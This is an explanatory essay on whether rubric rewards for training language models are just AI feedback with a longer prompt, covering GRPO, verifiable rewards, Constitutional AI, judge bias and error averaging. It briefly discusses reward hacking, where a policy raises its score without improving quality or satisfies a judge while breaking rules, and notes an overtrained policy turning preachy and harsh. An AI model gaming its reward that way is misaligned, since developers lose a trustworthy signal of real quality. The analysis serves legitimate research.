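# Are rubric rewards more than AI feedback with a longer prompt?

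## How a rubric reward is computed

Rubric reinforcement learning trains large language models on tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right. A second language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and training shifts the first model toward answers that meet more of them. The method spread in 2025, after a related technique had brought quick gains in mathematics and programming and researchers wanted the same for medicine, science and long-form writing. Developers had already been using one model to grade another for years, and critics think the rubric method only adds more detailed instructions.

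### Training on a score

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then adjusts it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Researchers call the model being adjusted the policy. The best-known rubric experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

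GRPO works on one prompt at a time. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in the company's later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A scorer of some kind gives each answer a number, the reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

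The update then makes answers above the average more likely under the policy and answers below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) summarizes the algorithm. To keep the steps small, the algorithm also caps how much any single update gains from changing an answer's probability and penalizes the policy for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

Only comparisons within the group count, so a scorer that adds two points to every answer doesn't change the advantages. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) points out that if the answers in a group are too alike, the signal vanishes and learning stalls. The same happens if the scorer gives every answer 8 out of 10. A good scorer for this purpose must therefore put sixteen attempts by the same model at the same question in roughly the right order, which is harder than telling a good answer from a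 bad one.

### Where the score comes from

In mathematics and programming, a program can score the answers. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy had to give its final math answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a simple rule compared it with the known solution. For code, the system ran the policy's program against prepared test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The check supplies ground truth, a fact about the answer's quality that does not depend on any judge's opinion. The Tulu team also tried adding a learned model's scores to the check, but on grade-school word problems the check alone worked better and the combined reward was noisier.

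Most chatbot requests have no such check. The older remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model outputs a single number, and the reasons for it are hidden in the network's parameters.

A model's judgments can replace human preference labels, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). For its general prompts, DeepSeek built 66,000 training pairs by having another of its own models pick between answers. That model judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled so that any bias toward the first answer would average out. DeepSeek used the resulting reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward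 without improving the quality that the reward was meant to measure.

A developer can also drop the reward model and prompt a capable language model, called an LLM judge, to evaluate the answers. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes the usual formats. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers. A Likert judge rates a single answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. A reference-guided judge does the same but also sees a trusted answer to compare against. GRPO can use the ratings from the last two formats directly, but the trainer has to convert a pairwise judge's choices into numbers, for instance by counting how many comparisons each answer in the group wins.

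### The rubric formula

A rubric is a standard, and an LLM judge is an evaluator. *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of the field by Liu, Jin and colleagues, stresses that the two are separable, since a judge can score without a rubric and a human can apply one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rubric. Holistic rubrics yield one overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several dimensions on their own scales, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Rubric rewards mostly rely on atomic rubrics, so the judge decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, not how well.

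The standard formula appears in Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI that compared this kind of training with training on plain judge scores in medicine and science. Each prompt has its own list of k criteria. Criterion j carries a weight wⱼ, and the verdict cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, as a share of all the weight available:

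r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

With positive weights, the result lies between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable across prompts with long and short rubrics. The division hardly matters in GRPO, because all answers in a group share the same denominator and the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group.

Gunjal and colleagues note that RLVR is a special case of this formula. If the rubric has a single criterion with weight 1, and a program decides whether the answer matches the known solution, the rubric reward is the verifiable reward. The formula is the same whether a program or a language model supplies the verdicts. People disagree about the source of those verdicts, so showing that rubrics formally generalize RLVR does little to settle the disagreement.

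There are two ways to turn a rubric into a numerical reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and the weighted verdicts are added up. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with a label for the importance of each criterion, and returns one overall score. Explicit aggregation takes more compute. The medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* average 7.5 criteria, and the team sampled 16 answers per prompt, so explicit aggregation needs about 120 verdicts per prompt, compared with 16 scores for implicit aggregation. But it records which criteria an answer failed, and a developer can change a weight and see the effect. Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle and hard to tune. Liu and colleagues object that with implicit aggregation nobody can see how much each criterion contributed to the score.

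### A worked example

One rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' paper is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much alkali the blood lacks) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is also risky.

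The rubric has seven criteria in four categories. For training, the team weighted Essential criteria at 1.0, Important at 0.7, Optional at 0.3 and Pitfall at 0.9. The team phrased Pitfall criteria positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding a likely mistake. The table applies one criterion from each category, slightly reworded, to three invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
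|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | met | met | not met |
| Important: shows the steps, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | 0.7 | not met | met | met |
| Optional: notes that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis | 0.3 | met | not met | met |
| Pitfall: avoids leaving out the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | met | not met | met |
| Reward | | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 1.7 / 2.9 = 0.59 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

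Answer A gives the right dose and the right warning but skips the arithmetic. Answer B does the arithmetic and gives the right dose but omits the warning. Both scores look reasonable. Answer C shows its working, reads the base deficit correctly and warns about overcorrection. Its score is harder to justify, because it is higher than B's even though C recommends the wrong dose.

If the three made up a whole GRPO group, the average reward would be 0.67. Training would make A more likely and B and C less likely, but it would push B down about seven times as hard as C. On this group at least, training would favor covering the other points over getting the dose right.

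Under the same weights, the full rubric's seven criteria add up to 5.3, and an answer that meets all of them except the dose still scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. Yet Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote the rubrics that a response missing an Essential criterion is invalid. A weighted sum cannot enforce that. To enforce it, a developer would have to set the reward to zero whenever an Essential criterion fails, or trust an implicit judge to do so without being told.

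A Likert judge would receive much less information. The prompt Gunjal and colleagues used describes the judge as an expert evaluator, includes the question and one answer, and requests a whole-number rating of overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The prompt doesn't mention 150 mEq or overcorrection. A judge that knows the medicine might well rate B far above C, and so do better than the weighted sum, but one that doesn't can judge only by tone and apparent thoroughness, and C looks good on both.

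The reference-guided prompt adds the trusted answer, including the 150 mEq figure, and an instruction to weigh accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness against it. The prompt for implicit aggregation instead adds the list of criteria and an instruction to "consider all rubrics holistically", and the judge again gives one whole number from 1 to 10. This prompt differs from the Likert prompt only in the list and a couple of sentences on how to use it.

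### Where a model's opinion enters

A rubric reward is a weighted sum of judgments about whether an answer meets each criterion. The sum makes the reward look mechanical, but a language model can write the criteria, set the weights, and make the judgments.

*Rubrics as Rewards* used two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, to write the criteria. Each model was given the question and a reference answer and told to produce 7 to 20 self-contained items. A rubric written by a model is called synthetic, and here the reference answer grounds it in something outside that model. How well it does so depends on the source of the reference, which the paper says can be an expert or a stronger language model. Other rubrics are written by people, such as the about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing chatbots.

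A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, did the judging during training. Some criteria leave more room for opinion than others. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on training methods, Lambert gives a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion, that the answer includes exactly five distinct artifacts, can be checked by counting. Another, that the answer uses engaging language that stimulates curiosity, is phrased as a yes-or-no item but is still a matter of opinion, and two competent judges could disagree about it indefinitely.

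The models that wrote the criteria also sorted them into the four categories, and the researchers then chose a numerical weight for each category by hand. Implicit aggregation doesn't use those numbers, and the judge weighs the criteria internally. Weights also need not reflect importance. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep human-set weights as the standard for evaluation, but during training they shift weight toward criteria that the current policy can learn from.

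A person or a program could replace the model at any of these steps. The method is RLVR if a program does the judging and a known solution is the only criterion. If a model does every step without a reference answer, the method is hard to distinguish from ordinary AI feedback, and Lambert's slides introduce rubrics as "prompt-specific AI feedback". Most published systems fall between these two cases.

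The dispute is whether a rubric reward contains any information about an answer's quality that the same judge could not give in a single overall score. If it does, the judge must either make fewer mistakes when it scores one criterion at a time, or get information from the rubric that it did not already have.

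## The case that a rubric is only a longer prompt for an AI judge

A skeptic would say that rubric rewards are only AI feedback with a longer prompt, at least when a model writes the rubric. The mildest version of this view is that training on rubric scores is a kind of RLAIF, because a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. A stronger version is that a synthetic rubric adds no information about an answer's quality that the models did not already have. The strongest is that developers could therefore get any gain from rubric training by prompting the judge better, and that the method has the same limits as other AI feedback.

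No researcher seems to have defended all three in print. The position has to be pieced together from writers who recommend rubrics but describe them in deflating terms, from older methods that closely resemble rubric training, and from a short argument about information.

### Who calls rubrics AI feedback

Lambert's (2025) textbook on training chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers rubrics in its chapter on AI feedback, under the heading "Rubrics: AI Feedback for Training". The Manning print edition, in its *Synthetic data* chapter, adds "prompt-specific" to that heading, matching the course slides. The slides also place rubric training at the frontier of "AI-feedback-driven training". Lambert does not mean this as criticism. He credits rubrics with gains in scientific reasoning and factuality, and calls them a "very general tool".

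Wolfe more bluntly calls a rubric "just a scoring prompt" that spells out detailed criteria. In Wolfe's account, developers first gave LLM judges one general scoring prompt, then found that scores became more reliable when they wrote a separate prompt for each criterion and described the grading process step by step. Then they wrote prompts for particular domains, for particular tasks, and finally for single questions. Judge prompts gradually became more detailed until people started calling them rubrics. But Wolfe also concludes that rubric training is becoming a viable and general tool, so "just" refers to where rubrics came from, not whether they work.

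People who build rubric-based systems also trace them to AI feedback. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which describes a method for writing new criteria during training, credits earlier work at Anthropic with pioneering reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) using a fixed set of principles.

Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separates RLAIF from RLVR by whether the reward comes from an AI proxy or an external check. By that test, a rubric reward is AI feedback whenever an LLM judge gives the verdicts, even if a physician wrote every criterion. This classification is hard to dispute, but it settles very little because it identifies only the grader, not who wrote the criteria.

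### Constitutional AI, direct scoring and rule-based rewards

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was the earliest of the forerunners and gave RLAIF its name. The researchers set out to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. They wrote 16 short principles. In one, they asked the model which of two responses was less harmful and told it to choose the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

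For each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, the policy generated two answers. The team asked a feedback model to choose between them using one principle drawn at random, and used the probabilities it gave to each answer as labels. They mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the combined set, and used its score as the reward.

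The human contribution on harm was therefore 16 principles and a few worked examples. Bai and colleagues remark in a footnote that the principles involve so few bits of information that those bits deserve careful study. The feedback model supplied everything else in the harm labels, including which of two answers to a given prompt was worse. In an earlier stage, where the model criticized and rewrote its own answers, the team varied the number of principles and saw no significant effect on harmlessness scores. A skeptic could read this as a sign that written principles mainly draw out what a model has already learned. The evidence is thin, though, because many of the 16 principles were near-duplicates, and using all of them for the preference labels gave a noticeably more robust preference model than reusing one.

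Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google paper, took out the preference model. In what they call direct RLAIF, the researchers write a prompt that tells a judge how to rate an answer from 1 to 10. They read off the probability P(i) that the judge gives to each rating i and take the weighted average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The reward is this score rescaled to between −1 and 1. The method is the Likert judge that later rubric papers use as their baseline, refined so that a judge split between 7 and 8 gives a score in between.

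Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, come closest to the modern rubric, and they describe their own method as AI feedback. Their complaint about Constitutional AI was that an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model a great deal of discretion. At OpenAI they started instead from a detailed policy on which requests a chatbot should refuse and in what style. They broke the policy into yes-or-no propositions, for example that the response contains a short apology, or that it contains language judging the user. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of an answer, and the team combined these estimates φᵢ in a weighted sum:

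total reward = helpfulness score + (w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ)

The helpfulness score came from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons. The sum had between 18 and 23 terms, depending on the kind of response the policy called for. Apart from the helpfulness score, this is nearly the rubric formula, except that the verdicts are probabilities instead of 0 or 1, and the team fitted the weights to ranked examples instead of choosing them by hand.

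On a measure that balances safety against needless refusals, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the method's lead over a model with no safety training was much smaller.

| Method | Who wrote the standard | What applied it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Researchers: 16 general principles | A feedback model choosing between two answers | Score of a preference model trained on AI labels for harm and human labels for helpfulness |
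| Direct RLAIF (2023) | Researchers: a rating prompt for the task | An LLM judge rating one answer | The average rating, rescaled |
| Rule-based rewards (2024) | Researchers: a policy broken into yes-or-no propositions | A grader model estimating whether each is true | A fitted weighted sum, added to a helpfulness score |
| Rubrics in medicine and science (2025) | A language model working from a reference answer: 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt | An LLM judge, criterion by criterion or all at once | The share of weight met, or one overall rating |

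Together, the three forerunners had every part of the rubric method except a separate list of criteria for each prompt. This supports the skeptic's classification of rubric rewards as AI feedback. It gives less support to the skeptic's stronger claims, because people wrote the standard in all three cases. AI feedback has always involved human input, and the newer step was to have a model write the standard too. A synthetic rubric written without a reference answer contains even less human input than Constitutional AI used for harmlessness.

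### The no-new-information argument

Suppose a model writes the rubric from the prompt alone. Let x be the prompt, y an answer to it, W the weights of the model that writes the rubric (the numbers it learned in training), and J the weights of the judge. The argument has four steps.

1. The writer sees only the prompt, so the rubric R is a function of the prompt and the writer's weights: R = g(x, W).
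2. The judge sees the prompt, the answer and the rubric, so the reward is r = f(x, y, R, J).
3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives r = f(x, y, g(x, W), J). The rubric has dropped out, and the reward depends only on the prompt, the answer and the two sets of weights.
4. A Likert judge's score is s = h(x, y, J). If the same model writes the rubric and judges the answers, W and J are identical, and r and s are functions of exactly the same inputs.

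Now let q be some fact about the answer's quality, such as whether the dose it recommends is safe. Anyone who had the prompt, the answer and both sets of weights could compute the reward without being told it, so being told it would teach them nothing further about q. In the notation of information theory,

I(q; r | x, y, W, J) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, here given everything to the right of the bar. Models usually sample their outputs, which makes the reward partly random, but coin flips that have nothing to do with the answer's quality add only noise. The instructions that people give the rubric writer, such as how many criteria to produce and in which categories, do come from outside. They are the same for every prompt, however, so they can't supply the right dose for one patient.

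In the sodium bicarbonate question, the correct first dose was about 150 mEq, and the standard formula gives 780. If the rubric writer wrongly believes that the patient should get all 780 in the first four hours, it will make that an Essential criterion, and the judge will mark down every answer that recommends 150. The judge will do this consistently because checking for the figure 780 is easy, so breaking the grade into criteria makes the reward steadier but no more correct.

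Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early RLAIF debates that applies here: human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Averaging many verdicts reduces noise but doesn't correct an error that all the verdicts share.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the reward uses no human-written criteria, reference answers or programs. If a clinician writes the criteria, the clinician's knowledge enters the reward without passing through either model. A trusted answer shown to the rubric writer has the same effect, and so does a program that runs the policy's code or a search tool that fetches a document. Each breaks the first or second step, because the rubric or the verdict then depends on something besides the prompt, the answer and the weights. The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used for medicine and science drew on reference answers,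 so the argument doesn't cover the best-known experiment in the field. It would apply again to any prompt whose reference answer came from another model, but the reward would then depend on that model's weights too.

The argument is also mainly about errors caused by missing information. It is strongest for facts that a model never learned, such as the result of an obscure clinical trial. It hardly applies to mistakes that the same model would avoid by working more carefully. For example, a judge that is wrong about whether 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780 has all the information it needs and has miscalculated. Defenders of rubrics who say that judging one criterion at a time reduces error are talking about mistakes of this kind.

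The rubric writer can be a better model than the judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and the smaller GPT-4o-mini applied them. The fourth step fails here because W and J differ, and the judge may well receive facts that its own weights lack. The third step still holds, and the reward contains nothing that was not already in the writer or the judge. Knowledge has moved from the larger model to the smaller one, and through the reward into the policy. This is a form of distillation, the general practice of passing abilities from a stronger model to a weaker one, done here through a written list.

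Having a larger model write the rubric for a smaller judge can be a sensible way to save money. The larger model runs once for each prompt, while the judge grades 16 answers every time the prompt comes up in training. The developer gets part of the larger model's knowledge at roughly the smaller model's price. But the larger model could use all of its knowledge if it graded the answers itself, and the smaller judge cannot tell from the rubric where the larger model is wrong.

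### Whether the gains are only those of better prompting

Training on such a reward can still improve a policy, as direct RLAIF shows. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same model checkpoint as the judge and as the starting policy, with a general rating prompt and no reference answer or program. Human raters preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time. Policies trained on AI feedback tend to write longer answers, which can sway raters, but the paper's main RLAIF comparisons held up after a correction for length.

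A reward without outside information can still be useful, probably because a model can often recognize a better answer more easily than it can write one, and training on its own ratings makes the better answers more frequent. A skeptic can still argue that rubrics help for the same reason that plain judge scores do, and that their advantage over plain scores should be about what a developer could get from any other good prompt.

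Under implicit aggregation, a rubric is literally a longer prompt. The judge gets the ordinary rating prompt with a list of criteria added, and returns the same 1-to-10 score. This version also did better in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments. Explicit aggregation fits the description less well, because the judge answers several short prompts and a formula combines the results using weights that a person chose. A skeptic can fairly reply that asking a model several narrow questions is also prompting, but that stretches "a longer prompt" to include almost anything one can do with a judge.

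Lee and colleagues found that more detailed prompts made little difference to how often an AI labeler agreed with human preferences between two answers. Their basic prompt essentially asked which answer was better, while the detailed one resembled the instructions that companies give to human raters. The added detail raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.4% for summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% for harmless dialogue, but lowered it from 67.8% to 67.6% for helpful dialogue. They also tried worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but even the best prompt they found for each task beat the basic one by less than three points. With eight worked examples in the detailed prompt, agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%. The researchers suspect that the labeler already understood helpfulness and harmlessness well enough that extra instructions added little.

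The choice of labeler mattered far more. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model and 62.7% for the smallest. A skeptic would expect these results, since on that view a more detailed standard helps only a little and the model applying it limits how high agreement can go.

These results don't fully apply to rubrics, however. The detailed prompts of 2023 were written once for a whole task, so they could give only general instructions, such as to consider accuracy and coverage. A rubric written for one question can include a specific figure, such as 150 mEq. The results therefore show that generic detail helps a competent judge little, but not how much specific detail helps.

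Mu and colleagues show more cleanly how the judge limits the result. They hand-labeled each proposition as true or false for 518 answers, then tested graders of four sizes on the same propositions. The written standard was the same for every grader, but mean accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest to 68%, 75% and then 94% for the largest. The smallest grader's verdicts were close to worthless. Even the 94% is probably too high, because the team had tuned the grader's prompts on those same 518 answers.

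Other weaknesses of AI feedback could easily carry over to rubric rewards too. Wolfe lists several known biases of LLM judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own text, and trouble grading questions they can't solve. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy trained on AI preferences may amplify the biases in them. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a policy for too long. It became overly harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or ended its replies with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

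Their remedy counts against the skeptic's view, though. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, and behavior seemed to improve, although this was their impression and they did not measure it. The feedback model did not apply whatever it knew about tone until the principles were rewritten. Similarly, a model could not work out from general knowledge that OpenAI wanted refusals to contain a short apology, because that rule records a decision by the company. A written standard can therefore add information about what its author wants, even when it adds no facts about the world. The more a synthetic rubric's contents are decided by models alone, the less this defense applies to it.

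### Whether rubric rewards generalize verifiable rewards

Gunjal and colleagues describe the method differently, stating in a formal remark that rubric rewards include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a special case. That would make rubrics the broader form of the most trusted kind of reward. The claim rests on treating RLVR as a rubric with one criterion and a program as its judge.

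The result is correct, but it depends entirely on the program. If a language model replaces the program and decides whether the answer meets the single criterion "the answer is correct", the formula and the weight stay the same, but the reward is now one model's opinion. The paper also notes that verdicts could take values between 0 and 1. With that extension, a Likert judge's rescaled rating fits the formula too, as one criterion ("this is a good response") with a weight of 1. A skeptic could therefore say that rubric rewards subsume plain AI feedback (RLAIF) just as they subsume RLVR, because the formula only describes how to add up verdicts.

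Wolfe attributes RLVR's success to its deterministic rules, which are harder to exploit than a neural reward model and so let developers train for longer with less risk of instability. Sharing a formula with RLVR doesn't make a rubric reward equally hard to exploit. Gunjal and colleagues write in their published abstract that their method "extends RLVR beyond verifiable domains". That is accurate about the training procedure, since a policy still learns by GRPO from an automatic score and nobody has to collect preference labels. But the method can't extend verification to domains they call unverifiable. Elsewhere they describe rubrics more modestly, as a middle ground between binary correctness signals and coarse preference rankings.

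The claim has more substance for rubrics in which a program can check some of the criteria. Let a be the share of the total weight on those criteria, v the fraction of that share an answer earns, and u the fraction it earns from criteria that a model judges. Then

r = a × v + (1 − a) × u

When a = 1, a program gives every verdict, as in RLVR, and when a = 0, all of the reward is AI feedback. A rubric for the museum exhibit might put 30% of its weight on things a program can count, such as the number of artifacts. The policy could then get up to 70% of the reward by satisfying the judge, even if it broke the countable rules. GPT-4o-mini judged everything in the medicine and science experiments, so a was 0.

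Defenders can say that the value of a understates how much a good rubric specifies. Lambert's phrase "nearly-verifiable criteria" fits many medical items. A competent judge can tell by reading whether an answer recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and will rarely get it wrong. But whether 150 mEq is the right dose depends on where the number came from, which could be a trusted reference answer or the rubric writer's own guess.

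## The reply that judging criteria one at a time reduces error

Someone who accepts the no-new-information argument in full can still defend rubric rewards. The same model, with the same knowledge and gaps, could measure an answer more accurately by judging several narrow questions than by giving one overall score. *Prosa* (2026), a rubric-based test of chatbots on real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion is much easier than an overall score, which requires the judge to combine many dimensions at once. Combining them makes scores harder to reproduce and takes a strong judge to do reliably.

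How much this helps depends on the kind of error the judge makes. Averaging many verdicts reduces random error, or variance, which scatters verdicts around the right answer in no consistent direction. It does not reduce systematic error, or bias, which shifts verdicts the same way every time, as when a judge favors long answers.

### How much averaging can remove

Take a rubric with K equally weighted criteria, so that the reward is the mean of K verdicts. Suppose the error in each verdict has variance s², and the errors on any two criteria have correlation p. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. Here there are K variances of s² and K(K − 1) ordered pairs with covariance ps²:

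variance of the sum = Ks² + K(K − 1)ps²

Dividing the sum by K gives the mean, and divides the variance by K²:

variance of the mean = s²(p + (1 − p)/K)

Only the part containing K shrinks as the rubric gets longer. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in the reward for s = 0.4, which fits a judge that gets one in five yes-or-no verdicts wrong (√(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4).

| Number of criteria | Independent errors (p = 0) | Correlated errors (p = 0.5) |
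|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.28 |

In an eight-item rubric, each criterion is worth 0.125. If the errors are independent, the typical mistake in the total score is about one criterion's worth. If they are correlated at p = 0.5, it is more than two criteria's worth, and a rubric ten times as long would need ten times as many verdicts but barely reduce it.

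Errors shared across criteria do not average out, and some sharing is likely because the same model reads the same answer for every criterion. If it misreads the dose in the sodium bicarbonate question, it may get both the dose criterion and the overcorrection criterion wrong. It may also give a confidently written answer the benefit of the doubt on all eight criteria.

When a study compares eight verdicts with a single overall rating, part of any gain could come from the extra calls. The fair control is the average of eight ratings from a Likert judge. The same formula applies to that average, with p now standing for the correlation between the errors of repeated ratings. For errors of the same size, judging by criteria has lower variance only if its errors are less correlated across criteria than the Likert judge's are across repeats.

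That condition probably holds, because a model that rates the same answer twice tends to give it a similar score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. Differences between repeats accounted for 7.8% of the variance in scores. Nine of the models met the study's standard for consistency after one call, and the other three after two. But consistency did not make them accurate. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the best model came closer to the human scores than the raters came to each other on only one set.

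Some of the error in that study would not matter for training. The models differed in average severity by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but a uniformly harsh judge gives GRPO the same signal as a uniformly lenient one. Disagreement about particular essays, which made up another 14.3% of the variance, is a problem because it can put the answers in the wrong order. Resampling the same model does not remove this disagreement.

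So the resampled Likert judge is likely to be only slightly better than a single rating. This helps defenders of rubrics but also limits what they can claim. If a single rating already has little random error, a rubric can't improve much on it by reducing that error. The advantage has to come from asking the judge different questions, so that it makes different mistakes.

### How separate criteria can reduce bias

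A judge giving an overall rating can reward length or style, or let one strong impression influence the rest of the assessment. Researchers who study human raters call the second problem the halo effect. Tone is much less likely to affect the judge's answer to a specific question, such as whether the response recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's sub-scores that remained after accounting for essay quality. When six cheaper models gave each of five sub-scores in a separate call, instead of all five at once, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. With those figures as p in the example above, the error for eight criteria would drop from about 0.25 to 0.21, a real but modest gain. Sunkavalli also found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human raters.

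*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from Peking University and Tencent, reports that when a judge reads a whole rubric at once, its verdict on one criterion can change if the other criteria are changed or the list is reordered. For the open model Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, 89% of verdicts were the same whether the judge saw the criterion alone or with the others. Because each conversation had several criteria, every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of conversations. Repeating the evaluation with different random seeds gave at least 98% agreement, so the shifts are systematic and averaging repeats would not remove them.

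This favors explicit aggregation, but the experiment measured consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. It checks their verdicts against human labels on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion. On all seven sets with graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. When Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The pattern held whether the language models read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

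Separate criteria do make a bias easier to find. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, one judge had a recall of 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity, so it caught most of the answers that were too short but missed most that were too long. An overall score would have hidden this difference. But a judge can still miss excessive length when asked about it directly, as this one did.

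### How separate criteria can add bias

When a judge scores with a rubric, anything the rubric's author left out does not affect the score. Chen and colleagues call this criteria gap bias and treat it as a structural consequence of listing the dimensions to be judged. A Likert judge might still notice a flaw the rubric's author did not anticipate.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the investment strategy and operating history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, which no single answer could cover. A rubric that a model wrote in one pass gave its highest weight to listing and describing every company, and an answer with a few lines on Apple, Amazon and others passed. When the model wrote criteria from five points of view, including a user's, a domain expert's and an educator's, the highest weights went to items such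 as admitting that the request was impractical and setting a narrower scope. A judge could apply either rubric accurately, but only the second would reward a sensible answer.

Redundant criteria cause a different distortion. If three items all test whether the answer cites a source, citation counts three times, and one misjudged citation produces three wrong verdicts. Graded scores can also distort the weighting. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the score gap between a met and an unmet criterion can be wider for one item than for another. Two criteria with equal weights then have unequal influence, even if the judge separates good from bad correctly on both.

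Adding up points also ignores how criteria depend on each other. Answer C in the sodium bicarbonate example earned 0.9 for warning against overcorrection even though it recommended the wrong dose. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes using a graph of these dependencies to adjust each score before the weighted sum. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from educational testing to estimate how hard each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, then infers quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. The policy trained this way met criteria at a rate 1.7 points above that of standard GRPO. Both methods repair the adding-up step, so they give some idea of how much the simple sum loses.

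### Usable information

The no-new-information argument assumes an observer who can work out everything that follows from the prompt, the answer and the model's weights. Defenders of rubric rewards can reply that no real judge has that much computing power.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the distinction precise. They start with a family V of predictors, meaning all the ways of guessing that a particular observer can carry out. Let H(Y | X) be the lowest average prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth, that any predictor in V can reach for Y after seeing X. Let H(Y) be the same quantity without X. Then

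usable information in X about Y = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a limited observer it can be much smaller, and computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An observer with the public key and unlimited time can recover the plain text by brute force, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same information about the sender's plans. An observer with limited time learns almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it adds a great deal of usable information even though it adds none in the ordinary sense.

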